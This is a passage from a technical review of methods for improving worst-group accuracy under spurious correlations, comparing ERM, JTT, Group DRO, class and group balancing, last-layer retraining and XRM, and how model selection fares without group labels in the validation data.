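Idrissi and colleagues compared the four balancing methods with ERM, JTT and Group DRO. They used a pretrained ResNet50 for the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. For every method, including those that train without group labels, they picked the best combination and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. All the methods do worse without such a validation set.

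The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out MultiNLI.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
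| RWY | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| SUBY | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| RWG | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| SUBG | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

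RWY and RWG make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in which labels they use. Knowing the group of every training example raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 points on three datasets and by 4.5 points on CivilComments, an average of 2.2 points. The smaller differences are within the noise. On CivilComments, RWY and JTT have almost the same worst-group accuracy (67.5% and 67.8%), as one would expect if JTT mainly upweights the toxic class there.

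On MultiNLI, SUBY scored 2.7 points below ERM despite training on 99.9% of the same data, so a difference of about three points may be noise. Idrissi and colleagues tested the differences between methods for significance and found only two clear ones. SUBY was worse than the other methods without group labels on CivilComments, and Group DRO was better than the other methods with group labels on MultiNLI.

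The equal budget of 50 draws probably disadvantaged JTT more than the other methods. On the image datasets, ERM has 105 possible combinations of the listed learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes, so 50 draws cover up to half of them. JTT's two extra settings raise the number of combinations to 1,890, of which 50 draws cover less than 3%. This may partly explain JTT's low score on CelebA, which had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. But a developer with limited computing time faces the same problem, and JTT also takes longer to train, with a median of 74 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for ERM, RWY and Group DRO and 5 for SUBG.

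### A better-tuned baseline

In this comparison, JTT closed 9% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, and RWY closed 39%. Liu and colleagues had reported that JTT closed 75% of the gap. Their figure becomes 78% when calculated from the average accuracies, as the 9% was.

| Average worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 61.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% | 78% |
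| Idrissi and colleagues | 73.5% | 74.1% | 80.5% | 9% |

ERM changed the most, gaining 12.2 points while JTT lost 3.3 and Group DRO lost 1.5. Replacing only the ERM average in the first row with 73.5% would lower JTT's share to 46%. Almost all of the remaining drop comes from JTT's lower scores.

Most of ERM's gain comes from CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 79.7%. Both papers' final ERM settings for this dataset had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, but Liu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 and Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1, a thousand times as much. The later combination was not among the three that Liu and colleagues tried. The higher accuracy doesn't seem to be due to chance, since the five best ERM settings in the later search all used a weight decay of 0.1 and scored between 75.4% and 80.8%.

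Ordinary training with a heavier penalty on large parameters gave much of the apparent benefit of guessing the groups, but Idrissi and colleagues needed group labels in the validation data to find how heavy to make the penalty.

Weak baselines have remained common. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, report 36% for ERM on CelebA, even though two of them also worked on the 2021 comparison. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still lists 47.2% for CelebA and 72.6% for Waterbirds, the figures from Liu and colleagues. JTT's original CelebA score of 81.1% is a 34-point improvement over a baseline of 47.2%, but a 1.4-point improvement over one of 79.7%.

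### The exception on MultiNLI

Group DRO's lead in the overall average comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0%, 8.4 points more than the next best method, RWG. Without MultiNLI, RWG and Group DRO tie at 81.3%, and SUBG is slightly ahead at 82.2%. JTT and RWY also close more of the gap when MultiNLI is excluded, at 14% and 57% respectively.

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too blunt for this dataset. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier needs other features to do well on the rest. SUBG removes the correlation between negation and contradiction by discarding 96% of the data, and RWG has a similar effect because its best run stopped after two epochs. The classifier then learns less about other features, which offsets what it gains from ignoring negation. Group DRO can correct the correlation more gently because it adjusts each group's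 weight according to its loss. They illustrate this with a single hand-picked sentence pair, in which only the Group DRO model gave weight to the crucial word "remembering".

Later evidence supports part of this. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples while keeping the total amount of data constant. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1. Lost data can't explain the drop, so equal group sizes seem to be the wrong target for this dataset. They cite earlier work that found that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

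The per-group accuracies suggest why. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ERM already classified 94.5% of the contradictions with a negation word correctly. That group makes up 5% of the training examples, but RWG still gives it a sixth of the total weight, whereas Group DRO would lower its weight as soon as its loss fell below that of the other groups.

### Why subsampling the classes fails

SUBY did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets and about as well on CelebA, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it. They suggest that its random draw can miss the few examples of the worst group. That explanation doesn't fit the group counts on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the smallest groups (waterbirds on land and blond men) belong to the smaller class, which SUBY keeps in full.

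LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give a better explanation for Waterbirds. The larger class, landbirds, includes a small group of 184 landbirds on water. SUBY cuts landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which leaves about 56 of these images and lowers their share of the training set from 3.8% to 2.5%. The background remains as good a clue to the class as before, because 95% of each class still appears on its usual background, but the network has fewer exceptions to learn from.

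On CelebA, the larger class has no small minority group, because people who are not blond are split almost evenly between women and men. Subsampling the classes (SUBY) raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, and LaBonte and colleagues found it to be the best form of class balancing on this dataset. They conclude that it can work well unless the larger class contains a small minority group.

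Neither explanation accounts for SUBY's worst result, 51.2% on CivilComments. Each of the four coarse groups still has more than 11,000 comments after subsampling, and RWY, which balances the same two classes, reaches 67.5%.

### Why weights wear off

SUBG and RWG both make the groups count equally, so one might expect them to produce the same model. With light regularization and long training they don't. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain the difference with a small model. Each example has a class $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either $1$ or $-1$, and the classifier sees three kinds of feature:

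$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

The core feature, like the shape of a bird, depends on the class $y$, and the spurious feature, like the background, depends on the attribute $a$. In most training examples $a = y$. The $N$ noise features carry no information about $y$ or $a$. But if there are many more noise features than training examples, each example has a nearly unique noise pattern, and the classifier can memorize the example by putting weight on that pattern. This hardly affects its predictions on other examples.

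With enough noise features, a linear classifier can fit the training set perfectly in many ways. Logistic regression without regularization then converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \; \min_i \; y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$$

This is equivalent to choosing the smallest parameters that classify every example with a fixed margin. Memorizing an example requires larger parameters, so the solution tends to memorize as few as possible. A classifier that uses the spurious feature only has to memorize the exceptions, and its squared norm grows with their number, $n_{\min}$. One that uses the core feature has to memorize every example whose core feature is too noisy, and its squared norm grows with the size of the training set, $n$.

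Suppose that bird shape were too unclear in 10% of the Waterbirds training images (an invented rate). A classifier based on shape would have to memorize about 480 images, while one based on the background would have to memorize only the 240 exceptions to the background rule. After SUBG, 224 images remain and half of them are exceptions, so the shape classifier would have to memorize fewer images (about 22) than the background classifier (112).

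RWG doesn't change how many images each solution has to memorize. Nor do its weights appear in the formula for the maximum margin. To see how they drop out, write $c$ for the overall size of the parameters and $m_i$ for the margin of example $i$ at $c = 1$. Once the classifier fits every example well, the logistic loss of an example with weight $\lambda_i$ is approximately

$$\lambda_i\, e^{-c\,m_i} = e^{-c\,\left(m_i - \frac{\ln \lambda_i}{c}\right)}$$

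Giving an example weight $\lambda_i$ therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by $(\ln \lambda_i)/c$. RWG gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is a margin difference of 0.41 at $c = 10$ and 0.004 at $c = 1000$. When the training data are separable, larger parameters always lower the loss, so $c$ keeps growing and the effect of the weights disappears. Weight decay or early stopping keeps $c$ small enough for the weights to matter. Subsampling works without either, because the discarded examples no longer constrain the boundary.

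Sagawa and colleagues proved in 2020 that a classifier trained with a reweighted objective can do worse than guessing on its worst group. Its error there is at least two thirds if at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples fit the spurious correlation, the spurious feature has very little noise, and there are enough noise features. Without the noise features, the same objective can keep worst-group error below one quarter. The 2,000 to 1 imbalance is far more extreme than the 19 to 1 of Waterbirds, so the theorem shows that the failure can happen but doesn't predict how large it will be on real data.

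They found the same pattern with real images. On CelebA, they trained a small ResNet with reweighted groups and varied its width. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the widest ones, which fit the training set perfectly, fell below 40%. With subsampled groups, wider networks did better, and a wide one reached 84.9% after training on 3.4% of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues tested this on all four datasets by allowing only weak weight decay and no early stopping. On average, SUBG lost 1.5 points, RWG 12.0 and Group DRO 10.3, which would leave SUBG at 77.3% and Group DRO at 70.2%. SUBY also subsamples but lost 8.5 points, presumably because it leaves the groups within each class unbalanced.

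The result about weights extends beyond linear models. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves that positive weights leave the limiting maximum-margin problem unchanged in a class of very wide networks, though they can alter the path of training. According to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), a standard method for generating synthetic minority examples also has no effect on the limiting solution in separable linear problems. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work that restored the effect of balancing by changing the loss function.

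### What weights do early in training

RWY and RWG both did well in the 2021 comparison, though they would be useless for large networks if only the limit of training mattered. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it had improved at all three by step 70.

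In a simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to its strength in the label matrix. Distinctions between common classes are about $\sqrt{R}$ times stronger than those between rare ones, where $R$ is the size of a common class divided by the size of a rare one. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their size makes the model learn all distinctions at the same speed. Training reaches the same final state with or without the weights, so the benefit is temporary. The experiment measured progress on the training data for rare classes, so applying its result to groups and test accuracy is an extrapolation.

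Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that early stopping helps because it makes RWG resemble subsampling. RWG draws examples with replacement, so a short training run repeats the rare images many times and leaves out some of the common ones. They estimate that RWG draws 44% of the majority examples on CelebA at least once in three epochs, but 44% is the figure for one epoch, if an epoch has as many draws as there are training images. Three epochs give 83%, and the 6.2 epochs they list for the best run give 97%, so the resemblance is weak on CelebA. It is somewhat closer on Waterbirds, where the best run stopped after three epochs and would have included about 64% of the landbirds on land, and each waterbird on land about 64 times.

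### When throwing away data helps

Chaudhuri and colleagues show why discarding examples can improve a maximum-margin classifier, although learning theory usually predicts that more data lowers the error. A maximum-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples.

When two classes are normally distributed along one feature, with the same spread but different means, the boundary lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is about 2.3 above it. If the lower class has 10,000 examples and the upper class has 100, the boundary moves about 0.7 standard deviations from the midpoint between the means towards the smaller class,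 which is then misclassified more often. Reducing both classes to 100 examples puts the boundary back near the midpoint.

This depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, the most extreme of 100 examples is already within about 0.01 of the end, so adding 9,900 more moves the boundary by only about 0.005. Discarding data does not help in this case, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that with some positive probability the full data give the lower error.

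They call the condition for a benefit "heavy tails", which may mislead readers. Their theorems cover distributions such as the normal and the exponential, whose tails are unbounded but light in the usual statistical sense. Their analysis does not cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in that sense, such as the Pareto.

When the groups are unbalanced but the classes are not, the direction of the boundary changes instead of its position. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM converges to a classifier that uses the spurious feature if the large groups' extremes reach further than the small groups' by more than the distance between the two attribute centres. If the difference in extremes becomes negligible compared with that distance, ERM converges to the classifier that ignores the spurious feature. For normal distributions and groups as large as the biggest and smallest on Waterbirds,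 the extremes differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only attributes whose values overlap considerably. The 2020 theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers nearly the opposite case, a spurious feature with almost no noise. Both papers recommend subsampling, but for different reasons, and it isn't clear which explanation is closer to what happens in a trained network.

To connect the theory with practice, Chaudhuri and colleagues kept a trained network's features and refitted its last layer on a balanced subset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large when they kept only the four main directions of variation in the features. The features of each group did have tails. These results are compatible with their explanation, but the memorization account also predicts an improvement.

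Hill and colleagues cast doubt on how often training reaches the maximum-margin solution. They retrained only the last layer, which is ordinary logistic regression, where the theory should fit best. The classifier still hadn't converged to that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also correlated weakly with its test accuracy, at about 0.3 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. The theory may describe where long training pushes a classifier, but it can't by itself explain the accuracies in the 2021 comparison.

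### Later tests of class balancing

RWY was the best method without group labels in 2021, but it does much worse without well-timed early stopping. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned larger pretrained networks with standard settings and no early stopping, until the training loss was almost zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing, whether they sampled the rarer class more often (as RWY does) or gave its loss more weight. They suspect the networks overfit to the small group within the rarer class, such as blond men, whose images are repeated many times during training.

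The two results are compatible. Idrissi and colleagues also saw RWY peak early and then decline, and their best CelebA run stopped after about 19 of 60 epochs. LaBonte and colleagues found that well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. RWY's lead over JTT therefore depends on stopping at the right time, and in 2021 choosing that time relied on group labels.

As a remedy, LaBonte and colleagues propose mixing the two kinds of balancing. They discard part of the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then draw both classes equally often. The network trains on more of the larger class than under SUBY and repeats the smaller one less than under RWY. The best worst-group accuracy was 81.1% on Waterbirds, with a 2:1 mixture, and 77.6% on CivilComments, with a 3:1 mixture. On CelebA, plain subsampling remained best, with 74.1%. Despite the newer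 networks, the Waterbirds and CelebA figures are 5 and 9 points below those of RWY in 2021. The gap probably reflects how much extensive tuning had contributed to the earlier results.

The form of balancing also changes the effect of model size. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that larger networks did worse on the smallest groups when the groups were reweighted. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3 million and about 100 million parameters and found that larger ones generally had higher worst-group accuracy, provided the class balancing was suitable. The improvement was up to 12 points for models that fit the training data perfectly and up to 40 points for those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

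Even a well-chosen balance leaves differences between the groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that, within a class, the minority group's features in the trained networks almost always varied more along their main direction than the majority group's. The theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that all groups have the same shape, so they leave out this difference, which equal group sizes would not remove.

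Hill and colleagues applied class balancing to last-layer retraining, the technique behind DFR. Without class balancing, retraining the last layer on held-out data with the same group proportions as the training set did no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. Earlier work had reported that such retraining improves worst-group accuracy. When Hill and colleagues varied the proportions, retraining clearly beat ERM only if the held-out data had a better group balance than the training set.

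They then traced the gains of two methods that use no group labels in training to the same cause. The first, class-balanced last-layer retraining, had looked strong on CelebA and CivilComments partly because its starting model was trained with the kind of class reweighting that collapses in long training. Its gain on Waterbirds came from refitting on half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. The second, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first model does poorly. This weighting raises the minority groups' share, as JTT's error set does. Without it, AFR reduces to class balancing.

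Retraining the last layer has a practical advantage over balancing the whole training run. On CelebA, upweighting the rarer class throughout training gave a very poor model, but refitting its last layer on class-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to about that of the best class-balanced ERM model. The features were evidently still useful, and the problem was only in how the last layer combined them. Since the benefit of retraining depends on how much it improves the group proportions, Hill and colleagues consider DFR, which balances the groups exactly, the likely upper limit for any last-layer method without group labels.

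## What is lost when validation data have no group labels

RWY, JTT, LfF and CVaR-DRO use no group labels in training, but researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the methods' settings and stopping points. A developer without any group labels must choose these by some other measure, and the loss in worst-group accuracy varies greatly with the measure.

### Selecting by average accuracy

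Without group labels, the obvious substitute for worst-group validation accuracy is average validation accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection using the average, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points. The table gives averages over the four standard datasets, and its fourth column is the third minus the drop in worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Loss |
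|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| RWY | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| SUBY | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| RWG | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| SUBG | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

A rare group, such as the blond men in CelebA, has little effect on average accuracy, so selecting a model by average accuracy can lead to one that does slightly better on everyone else and much worse on that group.

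Group labels mattered far more in validation than in training. Using them in training put RWG 2.2 points ahead of RWY, while RWY lost 13.1 points without them in validation. When models were selected by average accuracy, RWG fell behind RWY. Average accuracy probably doesn't favour the strong regularization or early stopping that reweighting needs. SUBG had the smallest loss and also depends least on either one.

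The accuracy losses of RWG, SUBG and Group DRO are somewhat artificial, because a developer with group labels for the training set could set some of those examples aside for validation. Those of the other four methods are more realistic. JTT ended up 3.5 points below ERM, perhaps because its two extra settings make a bad choice more likely.

### The paired scores in the XRM paper

Pezeshki and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies for three label-free methods, both with and without group labels in the validation data. The differences look very large, especially on CelebA.

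| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| JTT | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| EIIL | Yes | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| EIIL | No | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | – |
| LfF | Yes | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| LfF | No | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% |

However, these scores come from different papers. The JTT and LfF scores with validation labels on the first three datasets are from Liu and colleagues. All eight JTT and LfF scores without validation labels match results from Yang and colleagues, who wrote their own implementations and ran their own searches. Each difference therefore reflects both the labels and everything else that differed between the two studies.

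Yang and colleagues also ran both methods on Waterbirds with group labels, and there the labels made almost no difference. JTT scored 72.0% with labels and 71.2% without, a loss of 0.8 points instead of 15.5. LfF scored 75.2% with labels and 75.0% without. The scores with labels are also slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The search may have limited JTT's accuracy on CelebA. Liu and colleagues got their best result by stopping the first stage after one epoch. Yang and colleagues ran it for at least 20% of 30,000 training steps, or at least 2.4 epochs with their smallest batch size. No selection criterion could have chosen a one-epoch first stage, because the search didn't include one, so the fall from 81.1% to 48.3% is weak evidence of the value of labels.

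The EIIL scores are harder to trace. The 78.7% on Waterbirds is the original result of Creager and colleagues, but the scores without labels can't come from Yang and colleagues, who did not test EIIL. For CelebA with validation labels, *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 83.3% instead of 77.8%. For JTT on CivilComments, Liu and colleagues reported 69.3% rather than 64.3%. EIIL's fall from 77.8% to 41.7% is the largest in the table, but it can't be attributed to model selection without knowing whether the two runs were otherwise alike.

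Pezeshki and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their own experiments. They trained models with ERM on seven datasets and selected among them once with group labels and once without. ERM ignores groups in training, so only the selection differed. The average worst-group accuracy was 60.8% with labels and 58.3% without, a loss of 2.5 points. However, their selection without labels used a criterion other than average accuracy.

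### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

The substitute was *worst-class accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the class where it does worst, which requires only class labels. Yang and colleagues compared it with 13 other criteria on twelve datasets of images, text and medical records. For each model, they used a criterion to choose when to stop training, then compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that at the best possible stopping point, identified using the test set's group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy were lost by using each of two criteria, with standard deviations for the individual datasets.

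| Dataset | Selected by worst-class accuracy | Selected by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 11.7 |
| CelebA | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 18.6 ± 12.0 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 ± 2.9 | 3.7 ± 3.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 ± 5.2 | 13.7 ± 9.5 |
| Average of these four | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| Average of six datasets in the main comparison | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 2.4 | 10.2 |

This does not contradict Idrissi and colleagues, who tested only average accuracy as a selection criterion, and the two studies roughly agree on its effect. On the same four datasets, selecting by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by a mean of 16.5 points over seven methods in Idrissi and colleagues' study and by 10.8 points in the other. Their loss was probably larger because they used average accuracy to choose the hyperparameters as well as the stopping point. Yang and colleagues describe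 the loss reported in earlier work as over 20%, but in Idrissi and colleagues' results only SUBY lost that much.

Most of the advantage of worst-class accuracy comes from datasets with unbalanced classes. In six of the twelve datasets, one of two classes is at least three times as common as the other. On these, selecting by overall accuracy lost 16.4 points on average, and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 2.7. On the other six, where the classes are closer in size, the losses were 3.9 and 2.0 points. The extreme case is CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which about 90% of the images belong to one class. Selecting by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points there, and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4.

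A classifier can have high overall accuracy on such data while misclassifying most of the rarer class. One that labels every person in CelebA "not blond" would be right about 85% of the time, but its worst-class accuracy would be zero. The rarer class often contains the worst group too, so a criterion that penalizes low accuracy on that class also gives the group some protection.

Missing group labels cause only part of the remaining loss, because Yang and colleagues measured it against a choice made on the test set, and validation data with group labels would not always lead to that choice either. When they compared full model selection with and without group labels in the validation data, the average loss over all methods was below 2 points.

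However, their search may have made the labels look less valuable than they are. The loss can be large only if the candidates include a much better model that the selection criterion misses. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model on CelebA used a weight decay of 0.1 and scored 79.7%. Yang and colleagues did not list weight decay among the settings they searched, and Pezeshki and colleagues tried no value above 0.001. With group labels for selection, ERM reached only 55.1% on CelebA in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, and selecting by worst-class accuracy instead lowered this by just 0.8 points. None of these studies tested whether worst-class accuracy would have found the stronger weight decay.

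### When the errors lie inside a class

Worst-class accuracy should fail when the classes are balanced and each contains a small group with many errors. Suppose a validation set has two classes of 1,000 images, with 900 images of each class on its usual background and 100 on the other. A developer must choose between two models, each equally accurate on both classes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
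| Accuracy on the usual background | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the unusual background | 60% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |

Model A has higher overall and worst-class accuracy, but Model B is 25 points better on the worst group. Per-class accuracy does not reveal Model B's advantage because the errors are spread evenly between the classes. To see it, the developer would need to know which images have the unusual background.

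The ERM results of Pezeshki and colleagues partly fit this. Selecting without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on MultiNLI, whose three classes are equally common, and by 5.6 points on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with nearly balanced classes and the background as the attribute. But the largest loss, 6.8 points, was on CivilComments, where toxic comments are a minority, probably because worst-class accuracy doesn't separate toxic comments by the identities they mention.

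In CelebA, blond people are the rarer class, and few of them are men. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy corrects for the imbalance between classes, which is why it loses far less worst-group accuracy than selecting by overall accuracy, but it doesn't correct for the imbalance within the blond class. Blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 in the training set. At that ratio, a loss of just over 1.5 points for blond women outweighs a gain of 25 points for blond men, so selecting by worst-class accuracy can pick the model that is worse for the men.

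The average loss on CelebA was 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The loss can't be negative, because the comparison is with the best possible stopping point, so a spread larger than the mean implies that many models lost little and some lost a lot. A developer without group labels would not know which kind of model they had. When Yang and colleagues selected hyperparameters as well, ERM lost about the average amount, scoring 57.6% without group labels and 62.6% with them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores from the same benchmark.

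Waterbirds makes the criterion look better than it would be in practice, because about half of the waterbirds in its balanced validation set are on land. Accuracy on the waterbird class therefore depends as much on this worst group as on the easier group of waterbirds on water. Yang and colleagues trained JTT on Waterbirds from 11 pretrained networks, and in nine cases selecting by worst class gave the same worst-group accuracy as selecting by worst group. The two criteria would probably disagree more often if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

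### Using the labels to refit the last layer

A developer who has a small set of examples with group labels can use it for more than model selection. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that such a set is enough to refit the last layer of a network and reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy, as DFR does. If so, there is little reason to use the labels to tune a method that infers the groups.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained four variants of a network on Waterbirds without group labels, using the group-labelled validation set only to select the best version of each. Worst-group accuracy was between 69.0% and 81.2%. When they refitted the last layer on the same validation set, giving each group equal weight, it rose to between 90.3% and 91.6%.

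However, it matters which examples have group labels. Wang and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the network, on either training or validation data, again with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. The difference was much smaller on CelebA, at 87.6% and 89.4%.

They attribute this to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images on Waterbirds and 1,387 on CelebA. In six versions of a coloured-digit task, the difference likewise shrank towards zero as the smallest group grew. The network's memorization of the rare training images may also contribute.

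Published results suggest a smaller benefit outside Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues sort earlier methods by how they use validation labels. Among those that use them only for selection, Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), which uses a first model's errors to infer the groups, performs best on average. The table compares it with DFR.

| Method | Use of validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
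|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC | Selection only | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| DFR | Refitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

DFR leads by 4.4 points on Waterbirds, but the differences on CelebA and CivilComments are within the reported standard deviations. Even the lead on Waterbirds may come more from the balance of the validation set than from its labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DFR scored 91.0% on Waterbirds with group labels and 89.0% when it could balance only the classes. Hill and colleagues likewise found that refitting helps when the new data have better group proportions than the training set. A developer whose validation data are as skewed as the training data would need group labels to balance the groups, and would have few examples from the rare ones.

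The Waterbirds results support the argument of Pezeshki and colleagues, but on the other datasets refitting seems to do about as well as the best use of the labels for selection. Refitting is also much simpler than guessing the groups, which favours it when the accuracies are similar. It still requires selection, because the developer has to choose a network and a regularization strength for the new layer.

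### Model selection in recent work

ProME, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, trains a network without group labels and saves several versions during training. It then refits the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. Choosing a version before refitting might discard one with useful features but a poor last layer.

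Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. On CelebA, refitting a single saved version gave 86.9%, while choosing among several refitted versions gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on how they picked the candidates. On Waterbirds, refitting reduced the range across the four variants from 12.2 points to 1.25, which is within the noise. Accuracy before the refit therefore did not reliably predict accuracy afterwards, but choosing well could also add little. ProME also ranks the versions on the same validation data it used to refit their last layers, which favours versions that overfit that data.

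ProME uses group labels to track candidates, fit the last layer, tune the regularization and make the final choice, so it doesn't show how to select a model without them. Its worst-group accuracy averages 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. XRM with Group DRO averages 83.1% on the same datasets, and it sets its hyperparameters without human group labels, by counting how many training labels its networks flip. ProME leads by 0.2 points on CelebA, 5.0 on Waterbirds and 6.5 on CivilComments. Wang and colleagues copied the XRM scores from the original paper, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of what the validation labels add.

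The 2025 method of Park and colleagues uses group labels in training. Several baselines in their Waterbirds comparison are results that Yang and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which a developer could not do. Park and colleagues also trained their method on groups that EIIL had inferred in a coloured-digit task. The method reached an average accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for Group DRO on inferred groups. They list 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for this experiment but no validation images, so the experiment is not evidence about selecting models on validation data without group labels.

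## Methods that use no group labels at any stage

Unlike ProME and DFR, XRM needs no examples with group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues, who released XRM in 2023 and published it in 2024, report that Group DRO averages 80.4% worst-group accuracy over the four standard datasets with XRM's inferred groups and 80.5% with the annotated ones. That result depends on the training method and on how well Group DRO itself performs. Later label-free methods match the accuracy obtained with annotated groups on some datasets but not on others.

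### How XRM infers the groups

XRM (cross-risk minimization) looks for minority examples among a model's mistakes, as JTT does, but it uses mistakes on examples the network was not trained on, because a network can memorize its training examples. XRM also makes its networks more biased as training continues, so researchers don't have to find the right moment to stop training.

XRM trains two networks, called twins, and randomly assigns each training example to one of them. Each twin learns from its own half of the data and makes predictions for the other half. Every example $i$ therefore has a *held-out* prediction from the twin that did not train on it. Let $\hat y_i$ be the class that this twin favours, $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class, and $K$ the number of classes. At every training step, XRM replaces the example's label with $\hat y_i$ with probability

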